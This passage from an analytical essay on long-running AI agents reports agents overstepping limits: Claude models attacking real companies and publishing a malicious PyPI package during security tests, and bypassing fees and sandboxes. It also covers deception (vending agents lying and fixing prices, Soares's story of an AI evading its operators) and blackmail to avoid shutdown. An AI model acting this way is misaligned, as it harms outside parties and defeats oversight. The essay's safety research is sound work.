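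In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

in which k = 1 gives a constant failure rate and a smaller k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. The formula gives these success rates:

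| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

If k is 0.6, agents complete short tasks less often than the constant-rate model predicts, and very long tasks far more often. This weakens the optimist's reply, because an agent with a 6% success rate will still succeed many times if it makes thousands of attempts.

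### Does the risk really fall during a task?

The failure rate may appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. It then succeeds at 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The risk per minute stays constant within each task, but the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks in the first hour, so the second hour adds only the small risk from the easy ones.

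Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem affects METR's curves generally. Researchers can't use such a curve to rule out a risk that rises during each task, however precisely they measure the curve. Ord mentioned the effect of mixing tasks in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a task on both of two attempts as to pass a task twice as long once. If the risk rises during a task, passing both attempts is as likely as passing a single task that is less than twice as long.

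By this test, the risk rises for all five of the most capable models in METR's older dataset and for three of the five leading models with suitable runs in the newer one. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten models.

The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, the data would look the same. To settle this, researchers would have to run the same task at several lengths and insert errors along the way. The running-total experiments, where earlier mistakes made models less accurate, did something similar for a much simpler task. It is still unclear whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it gets further into real work.

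### From an hour to a week

The growth in task length is much clearer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

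In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

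The trend is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The same proportional increase in task length may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

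These gains undermine any safety argument based on a fixed failure rate. With a horizon of 59 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have completed a 40-hour task about once in two trillion attempts under Ord's original model, and about once in 600 with k = 0.6. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete the same task half the time under either model. Part of the improvement probably comes from better recovery from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by GPT-4 and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

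An agent can also fail a task without stopping. METR counts a run as a failure if the agent doesn't do what the task requires, whatever else it does. The agent in the simulated office failed in this sense but still changed the name on an administrator's account.

### Are the failures consistent?

A failing agent might be steadily pursuing the wrong goal, or it might just be making different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

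$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of total error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 for a model whose errors cancel out on average.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk. In all these areas, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Longer tasks are also harder, so they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent.

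On general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear.

In a separate experiment, small networks learned to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

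Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would partly support the optimist, because an agent has to stick to a thousand-step plan to complete it. But there are several reasons for caution.

Longer reasoning itself may not cause the incoherence. A model may instead reason for longer because it has already become confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

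Incoherence is also a share, the part of the total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while both kinds of error become rarer. For a single test that a model fails with probability p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to p, so the incoherence is 1 − p. A model that fails 90% of the time has an incoherence of 10%, and one that fails 10% of the time has an incoherence of 90%. The second model's incoherence is higher because it fails less often, not because it is more erratic in any worrying sense.

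More seriously, the measure compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether an agent is purposeful within a run. Suppose an agent fails a test in one run out of a hundred because it spends that whole run disguising a broken program as a working one. Its incoherence on that test would be 99%, even though its behavior in the failed run was coherent. An agent that pursued a different bad plan in every run could also score high on incoherence.

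The tasks had correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues think training had rewarded roughly the right thing. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve, so they recommend more work on badly chosen training goals.

Variance can also be reduced. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that averaging rarely works for actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. But a developer can still make a rare successful plan routine by resetting a test environment or by training a model on its successful runs.

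### From meltdowns to price-fixing

Business simulations show both how agents break down and what strategies they find when they don't. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine, which involved finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. Each job is simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs.

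Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the human player in the comparison, but its runs sometimes collapsed. In one, it mistakenly believed a delivery had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to do this and kept charging the $2 daily fee, which the agent tried to report to the FBI as a financial crime. The situation was strange, but reporting suspected fraud is a familiar response, and it was fairly reasonable given the agent's mistaken belief that the business had closed.

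Later versions of Vending-Bench are harder. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each with one machine (*AutoVend*, 2026). In February 2026, Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of about $8,000 over the year. The previous best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached about $5,500.

Opus 4.6 made some of this money dishonestly. Andon Labs reported that the model told a customer it had sent a refund that it never paid, and misled suppliers about how loyal a buyer it was to get better prices. In the Arena, it persuaded competitors to charge the same prices as it did. Nobody asked for these tactics specifically, but they are less surprising given that the agent's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance.

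People fixed prices and made false promises long before AI existed, and the training data surely include many accounts of both. The steps were ordinary too, mostly writing emails and setting prices. The setting was probably unfamiliar, though, because several AI agents were running competing vending machines. In a real market, the tactics would have harmed customers and suppliers, and price-fixing would have been illegal in most countries.

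The comparison also suggests that breakdowns had kept some tactics from appearing. An agent that loses track of its deliveries never gets far enough to organise a cartel, while a more reliable one does, even if both are equally willing. The final bank balance doesn't show which tactics an agent used, so someone had to read what the agent wrote to find them. *AutoVend* makes the general point that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

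### Better at projects than at ideas

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the tasks, which Epoch does regularly and which include graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and people graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. In October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

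In November, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

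That preference matters for the claim about ordinary steps because an agent that judges its first idea to be the best has no reason to look further. A research plan can't be checked automatically, as a formal proof can, so the agent has to rely on its own judgement.

METR found a similar weakness, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

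Results on paid freelance work look quite different. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often people judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

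Both sets of results can be right, because the tasks and the scoring differ. A freelance project usually comes with a brief that describes what the client wants, so an agent can do well by doing familiar kinds of work without a serious mistake. Epoch's research tasks also require the agent to decide what is worth doing. An agent can earn 82% of the marks on those tasks and still fail every one, because a piece of work with one serious flaw may be unusable. The results suggest that agents have become much better at finishing long jobs, while their ability to come up with good new ideas has improved less or is harder to detect.

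### How much protection is left

Suppose a harmful plan would take a skilled person 40 hours, and an agent attempts it 1,000 times. With a five-hour horizon, like that of Claude Opus 4.5, the agent would succeed about four times if its failure rate were constant and about 90 times if k were 0.6. With a 40-hour horizon, it would succeed about 500 times. These figures assume that the agent tries to carry out the plan and that the plan resembles METR's tasks. If so, breakdowns offered some protection against plans of this length at the start of 2026, but they offer little now if the agent can check its progress as easily as it can in software.

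Breakdowns probably still offer more protection against plans with slow or ambiguous feedback than against plans with clear feedback. An agent trying to win an official's trust over several months would rarely get a clear sign that its last step had worked, and would depend on the kind of judgement that Epoch and METR found lacking. Agents got far in the mathematics of 2026, where they had clear signals, but nobody has shown that the same models can do as well without them.

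Breakdowns don't prevent harm that takes only a few steps, and they can cause it. A confused agent with permission to delete files can do damage with a single bad command. Low success rates therefore indicate a greater risk of this kind of harm, even though they reassure people about elaborate plans.

The strategies that agents are known to have reached in these long runs are mostly familiar ones in new settings or combinations. The vending agents used old business tricks, and Epoch's models reused existing ideas. The recent proofs may contain something more original, but mathematicians are still working out how much. This is some evidence that long runs don't regularly produce strategies nobody has thought of. Familiar strategies can still be harmful, though, and a monitor that flagged only unheard-of ones would have missed the vending-machine cartel.

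## Have real agents reached unintended states by taking ordinary steps?

Real agents have reached harmful states partly through ordinary steps, but most documented incidents also include at least one plainly improper action. The most detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. Unlike the simulated vending-machine cartel, these tests affected real companies.

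Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of information called the flag. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) calls a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The four incidents were made up of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

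These and other cases fall into three groups, though many fit more than one. In the first, an agent does something normal for its task without recognising that its situation is new. In the second, harm builds up gradually over many steps. In the third, a single action is plainly improper, whatever came before it. The distinction matters because a reviewer who checks one action at a time has a good chance of catching an improper action but might approve every step of a gradual build-up.

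### The usual attack on the wrong company

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success, then searched for anything else the fictional company owned and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read their data and deleted an account, and stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

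Searching for and attacking a target's other systems is normal in such an exercise. The difference here was that the target was a live business. Opus 4.7 had evidence of this and wrote that the website was real, but it almost never considered whether it had permission. When Anthropic reran key moments, the question came up in the model's reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Further reruns suggest that the agent's behavior depended mainly on permission. Opus 4.7 acted on the real site in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when it also saw a record showing that the company was years old. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, it acted in 23% of reruns, and nearly always only read data. When a message from the operator forbade access, it acted in none. In all four runs of this test, the agent mistook the same company for the target, so the error was hardly a fluke.

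During an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target an address that another machine was using, which made the target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error, and it tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts it kept searching, which is a normal response to a missing target, and it found and took control of a machine belonging to an outside party. About 87% of its reasoning passages described the attacks as part of the exercise, and only 1% considered that the machine's owner might be unrelated to it.

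An internal research model also lost its target, which shut down automatically after 24 hours. This model did investigate whether the internet it had reached was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It then assumed that neighbouring machines were targets in other competitors' exercises and broke into one. A separate copy of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged that 66% of it pointed to the real internet, compared with the 31% that the original model had interpreted that way during the run.

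The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half of such runs would stop within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, though, and a model that has explained away one reason to stop may explain away later ones too.

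### One plan, 1,881 actions

The incident that most concerns Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5. It is the clearest example of a gradual build-up, although some of the steps were themselves improper.

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did | Normal for the exercise? | Sign of a new situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Used credentials from the exercise to reach the internet | Yes | The prompt had said there was no internet access |
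| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software | Plausibly, if the store was a copy | The sites it reached behaved like real ones |
| 85–560 | Tried to get an email address, a phone number and money | Opening an account, perhaps; looking for money, no | PyPI's defences against bots looked real |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package, which 15 outside systems installed | Only if the store was a copy | Unrelated systems were installing it |
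| 1456–1560 | Used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Only against a practice target | The database belonged to a real company |

When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning only three times. One of those times, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, and then decided that the internet was probably simulated.

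Anthropic changed its explanation after studying this evidence. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. This makes it harder to say that Mythos 5 failed to recognise a new state, because it had the evidence and could interpret it correctly, but mostly didn't while pursuing its plan.

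The state may still have been new to the model. Anthropic had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Many of its training environments are simulated, so the company suspects that its models assume they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model used this assumption to justify reckless or dishonest acts. The assumption was correct in those episodes but wrong on the open internet.

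Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 had settled on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package.

An instruction also had less effect when the model's own activity followed it. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone just before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of reruns. When one turn of the model's own activity came between the reminder and the action, it stopped in 55%, and with three turns, in 40%. The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. Like the self-conditioning in the running-total task, this is evidence that what an agent has just done affects what it does next.

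However, Mythos 5 had already chosen its plan by action 69, less than 4% of the way through the run, and spent most of the next 1,300 actions getting past obstacles. Planting malicious code in a public software store is also a well-known kind of attack, so the long run gave the model time to carry out a familiar strategy rather than leading it to a new one.

### The same model in a British test

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in July 2026 in a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the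 model internet access, so its being online was expected this time. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 treated the maintainer, a real person with no part in the test, as a simulated character.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, and then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when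 asked, that doing so would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had already failed at a cybersecurity exercise and could turn to an outside target. They divided an attack into five stages, from investigating the target to trying to deliver malicious code. The first two stages affect no one else. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models each reached it in at most 8%.

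These rates may not hold in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Claude models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that they were in an alignment test.

### How likely were the crucial steps?

An action that is normal for an exercise is not necessarily ordinary in the sense of having substantial probability under the model's policy. The closest thing to published probabilities comes from Anthropic's reruns of three decisions:

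- When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its PyPI plan, it went ahead in about 77% of reruns.
- When Opus 4.7 found the real company, it went ahead in about 83%.
- When the research model first turned to its target's neighbours, it went ahead in nearly all.

These actions were therefore ordinary for the models that took them, at least after what had already happened in the run. The exact figures depend on the method. In another experiment, which followed Mythos 5 for five turns from the same decision, the model acted outside its sandbox (the isolated test environment) in only about 45% of reruns.

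The reruns also show that an action can be ordinary for one model and not for another. Claude Opus 5 never went ahead from Mythos 5's position, but it nearly always did from the research model's. The actions were unacceptable even when a model was likely to take them, and none of this shows that they would be ordinary under a trusted base policy. A professional security tester, for example, would presumably confirm that the client owned a website before attacking it.

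### One step out of bounds

Other incidents can be explained without a long run. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude on the web. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of these cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

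Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents and says they had minimal impact, although some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some of these actions would be normal elsewhere. Agents often fill in web forms, and programmers want them to try another approach when the first one fails. Other actions, such as sending the police false information, would be improper even if the agent did nothing else. So would getting around a fee, because the fee itself shows that access is restricted. The same is true of breaking out of an isolated test environment, as several OpenAI models did in an escape the company disclosed on 21 July.

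METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps "clearly against the user's intention". METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found 18 in its own capability tests and 24 in public documents, and companies in the assessment shared the other two anonymously. It left out incidents from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

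METR (2026) scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope, and deception measures the steps it took to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, and an AI grader ranks the cases within each tier. Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs.

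These cases count against explaining incidents by ordinary steps alone. In each one, the agent took an action that a reviewer could have objected to as out of bounds without knowing where the run would end. Cases with plainly improper actions are also the largest published group, and only a few cases fit either of the other two groups. This is partly because METR's inclusion rule leaves out any run in which every action seemed acceptable, however badly it ended.

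Attacks that people carry out through an agent, such as the 2025 campaign using Claude that Smith (2025) reported, are a different matter. When a person splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, the strategy comes from the person.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

People publish incidents because they are striking. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating, but its list of 44 cases includes only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 21 of the 44 come from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models compare with others.

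*UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents, but the risk per run also depends on how many runs gave an agent the opportunity. Anthropic's searches give a partial estimate of this risk. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents comprising six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it found a fourth incident in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, comprising seven runs, but no others of similar severity. That is about one run in 69 million.

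The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because the larger search included many runs with little opportunity for this kind of harm. Neither rate measures how often an agent goes wrong once it has a task it can't complete and a way out of its test environment, and the risk in that situation may be far higher. In Anthropic's simulated exercises of this kind, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, although the program running the exercises was trying to provoke such actions.

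No one has published the probability of every step in a real incident. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, but a transcript doesn't show how likely each action was. The three runs that Anthropic studied most closely contain about 5,300 actions, and its reruns cover only a few points in them. We therefore don't know whether these runs consisted almost entirely of likely actions or depended on a few unlikely ones.

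## Does good conduct carry over to states that training never contained?

A new state is dangerous only if the agent behaves badly once it gets there, or if it can't undo what it has done. Suppose one agent enters a new state in half its runs but misbehaves in only one in 10,000 of those. A second agent enters a new state in just 1% of its runs but misbehaves in a tenth of them. The first agent does harm in one run out of 20,000 and the second in one out of 1,000, even though the second stays much closer to its training data.

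If good conduct carried over to every new state, reaching one through ordinary actions would matter mainly when the agent had made an irreversible mistake. An honest agent that has accidentally deleted the only copy of a database can report the loss, but it can't recover the data. If good conduct often fails to carry over, every new state is a risk, and long runs give an agent more opportunities to reach one.

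### A workaround made of harmless thoughts

Nate Soares of MIRI makes a pessimistic case in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), through a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it against deception, and it now has an internal mechanism that shuts down any thought leading in that direction. It still ends up evading its operators, in five steps:

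1. The AI has prepared a very long list of experiments and checks it for problems. It uses a technique that training has recently rewarded, which is to simplify a plan and look for flaws in the simple version.
2. It notices that longer instructions have caused disproportionately long delays, and estimates a chance of more than 1% that this list will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually occur because people are reading the instructions and deciding whether to reject them. The AI has no memory of any rejection, because its developers left those cases out.
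3. It looks for a pattern and finds that delays depend on the length and novelty of the instructions, and apparently on something about the operators. Its next thoughts would be about avoiding review, so the internal mechanism shuts them down.
4. A monitoring process treats the interruption as a malfunction. To get around it, the process translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links, a format that has worked for strategy games and network routing. Some points stand for operators, and the weights stand for how carefully they tend to check.
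5. A search of this network finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the list after a dozen much smaller requests.

The mechanism against deception doesn't respond to the last two steps because it has never had to work on abstract networks. Making it respond to them might damage the AI's ability to play games or route data. None of the techniques is deceptive on its own, and all of them have other uses, so developers can't train them away without severely weakening the AI. Soares argues that the AI deceives its operators because deception really would help it reach its goal, and a system that is good at finding useful facts tends to discover this.

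The monitoring process then translates the solution back into ordinary terms and finds that the AI already had all the knowledge it needed. The AI concludes that something must be blocking certain thoughts and starts repairing the fault. A footnote gives a more extreme case, in which an AI decides that a task is too hard and writes another AI to do it. Failing to copy the mechanism against deception into the new AI isn't itself a deceptive act.

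This story applies the claim about ordinary steps to an AI's thoughts instead of its actions. Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, but argues that an AI with different techniques would have some other weakness. That is plausible, though Soares doesn't estimate how often such a weakness would matter. Suppose the mechanism caught 99% of the combinations of harmless thoughts that produce deception, and its misses were independent. An AI that happened on three such combinations would have about a 3% chance of getting one past the mechanism, and an AI that tried 100 would have about a 63% chance. The AI in the story keeps trying because it treats every blocked thought as a fault to repair.

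Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the AI would use something as elaborate as a network search when a more mundane workaround should be easier to find. Soares thought the question was fair. The incidents of 2026 suggest that Xu was right to expect more mundane workarounds, since the models in the cybersecurity tests mostly convinced themselves that their targets were simulated. Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning.

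### An agent that wants to be honest

Soares sees two ways to solve the problem. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not actually serve. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that reveals how useful deception is, which would take a far better understanding of its workings than anyone has.

Several commenters on the essay replied that the first solution is less remote than it sounds. In the story, the AI wants to build something and has only a mechanism that blocks certain thoughts. An AI that also wanted to be honest would use its full intelligence to stay honest. It would look for ways its plans might mislead someone, just as it looks for ways an experiment might fail.

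One of them compared this to a business whose owners refuse to break certain rules. Somebody suggests turning the company's problem into an abstract network, having a computer search for a path through it, and hiring contractors to carry out the steps it finds. Nobody would have decided to do anything wrong, but the owners would see at once that this was a way around their own rules. They would refuse unless they could check what the contractors were going to do.

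Another commenter thought that an AI could treat a misled operator as a bad outcome, like a broken machine, and avoid it through ordinary planning. In Soares's story, the abstract network would then include a penalty for getting instructions past the operators unread, and the search would avoid that path for the same reason it avoids delays.

A reader defending a view close to Soares's replied that training is unlikely to produce such an AI. Building a particular thing is a definite goal, whereas deception takes countless forms and has no agreed boundary. Rewards and penalties would therefore give the AI a real desire to build the thing, but only a set of reflexes against the kinds of deception its trainers had penalised. Once the AI could examine how it worked, it would probably treat those reflexes as obstacles.

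The first side saw no reason why one desire must defeat the other. An agent can stably want two things, for example if it maximises

$$U = \ln A + \ln B$$

where A is its progress on the task and B is its honesty. If it has ten hours to divide between them and each grows in proportion to the time it gets, the agent spends five on each. It would never give up honesty entirely, since U falls without limit as B approaches zero. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training would produce one.

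The same side conceded that punishing an AI for deceiving may work worse than rewarding it for acting honestly. If training makes deception unpleasant for an AI, asking whether a plan is deceptive becomes somewhat unpleasant too, so the AI may avoid the question. People who hate being wrong often avoid looking for their own mistakes for the same reason.

Another objection was that people teach models other concepts that lack clear boundaries, such as poetry. The reply was that a model can get poetry slightly wrong without doing harm, but a slightly wrong idea of deception could leave a gap that a capable AI would find. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know how to reliably make an AI want to be honest. The outcome depends largely on whether training can instill that desire or only reflexes against lying.

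### Do abilities or values carry further?

Soares had already made a broader version of this argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicts that at some point a developer's AI will start to generalise well in situations far outside its training. He thinks its capabilities will carry over better than its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

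The prediction can mean two things. One is that a model's honesty is real but fails in unfamiliar states where its skill still works. The other is that training produces real skill but only something resembling honesty, so new states reveal a fault that was there from the start. The second meaning fits Soares's story better, since the AI there has never cared about honesty.

One common argument for the second meaning concerns errors in feedback. A lack of skill leads to failure fairly consistently, since a broken program crashes whatever anyone thinks of it, but human reviewers can reward only what looks honest to them. If reviewers prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth on 5% of questions, a model that always tells the truth gets 95% of the available reward, and a model that always says what reviewers will believe gets all of it. More training of the same kind favours the second model.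 *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that a model's main problem won't be confusion about what its supervisors want. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, which helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations, but the essay predicts that this will help values carry over much less.

Beren Millidge takes the opposite side in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Unlike Millidge's 2022 argument about amortised optimisation, this one doesn't require an agent to stay near its training data. Its reasons why values might carry further than abilities include these two:

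- Judging is generally easier than doing. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku in a minute, but solving it may take an hour. An agent should therefore be able to recognise a bad outcome in many situations where it couldn't have planned a good one.
- An agent that doesn't know whether something is good can assume that it is bad. This will sometimes cost it an opportunity, but it will usually do fine. Uncertainty about how the world works is harder to deal with, because an agent has to explore, and guard against its own ignorance in the right way, to achieve anything specific.

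A habit of caution would be especially helpful in a new state, because the unfamiliar surroundings that make the state risky would also lead the agent to stop.

Both points have gaps. Caution about one danger can lead an agent into another that it doesn't recognise. Soares's AI is also cautious, and it evades its operators to try to prevent a 200-year shutdown of the laboratory. It has no memory of a rejection that would show the delay to be harmless.

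Good judgement also has to control what the agent does to be useful. In the British tests of Mythos 5, the model could write that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. In that case, the model's judgement carried over to the new state, as Millidge's argument would predict, but its good conduct didn't.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith narrows the dispute to "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could successfully act against the people in charge of it. His plan begins with an AI that reliably follows instructions on safe inputs. The difficulty is then to ensure that it also follows them on dangerous ones. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he uses this distinction to argue against a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another MIRI researcher. He argues that an AI with very alien motives would still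 be safe if it followed instructions on the inputs that matter.

By this standard, many new states hardly matter. Two chatbots exchanging spiral emoji are in a very strange situation, but they have no opportunity to do damage. Many such opportunities may arise in a familiar situation if the agent has an administrator's password. Long runs matter because ordinary steps can take an agent from a safe input to a dangerous one. It might be given a password to fix one fault, find a second password in a configuration file, and end up with control of the whole network.

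Good behaviour so far doesn't settle the dispute. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. Soares would also expect early models to behave well, since reflexes against obvious deception may be enough to prevent deception by an AI that can't yet find the less obvious kinds.

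### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Experiments can at least show whether today's training carries over to today's new situations. Anthropic had a clear failure to study from a fictional test in which Claude Opus 4 and other 2025 models worked as agents inside a company. The models found out that an engineer was about to shut them down and learned from emails that the engineer was having an affair, and some resorted to blackmail.

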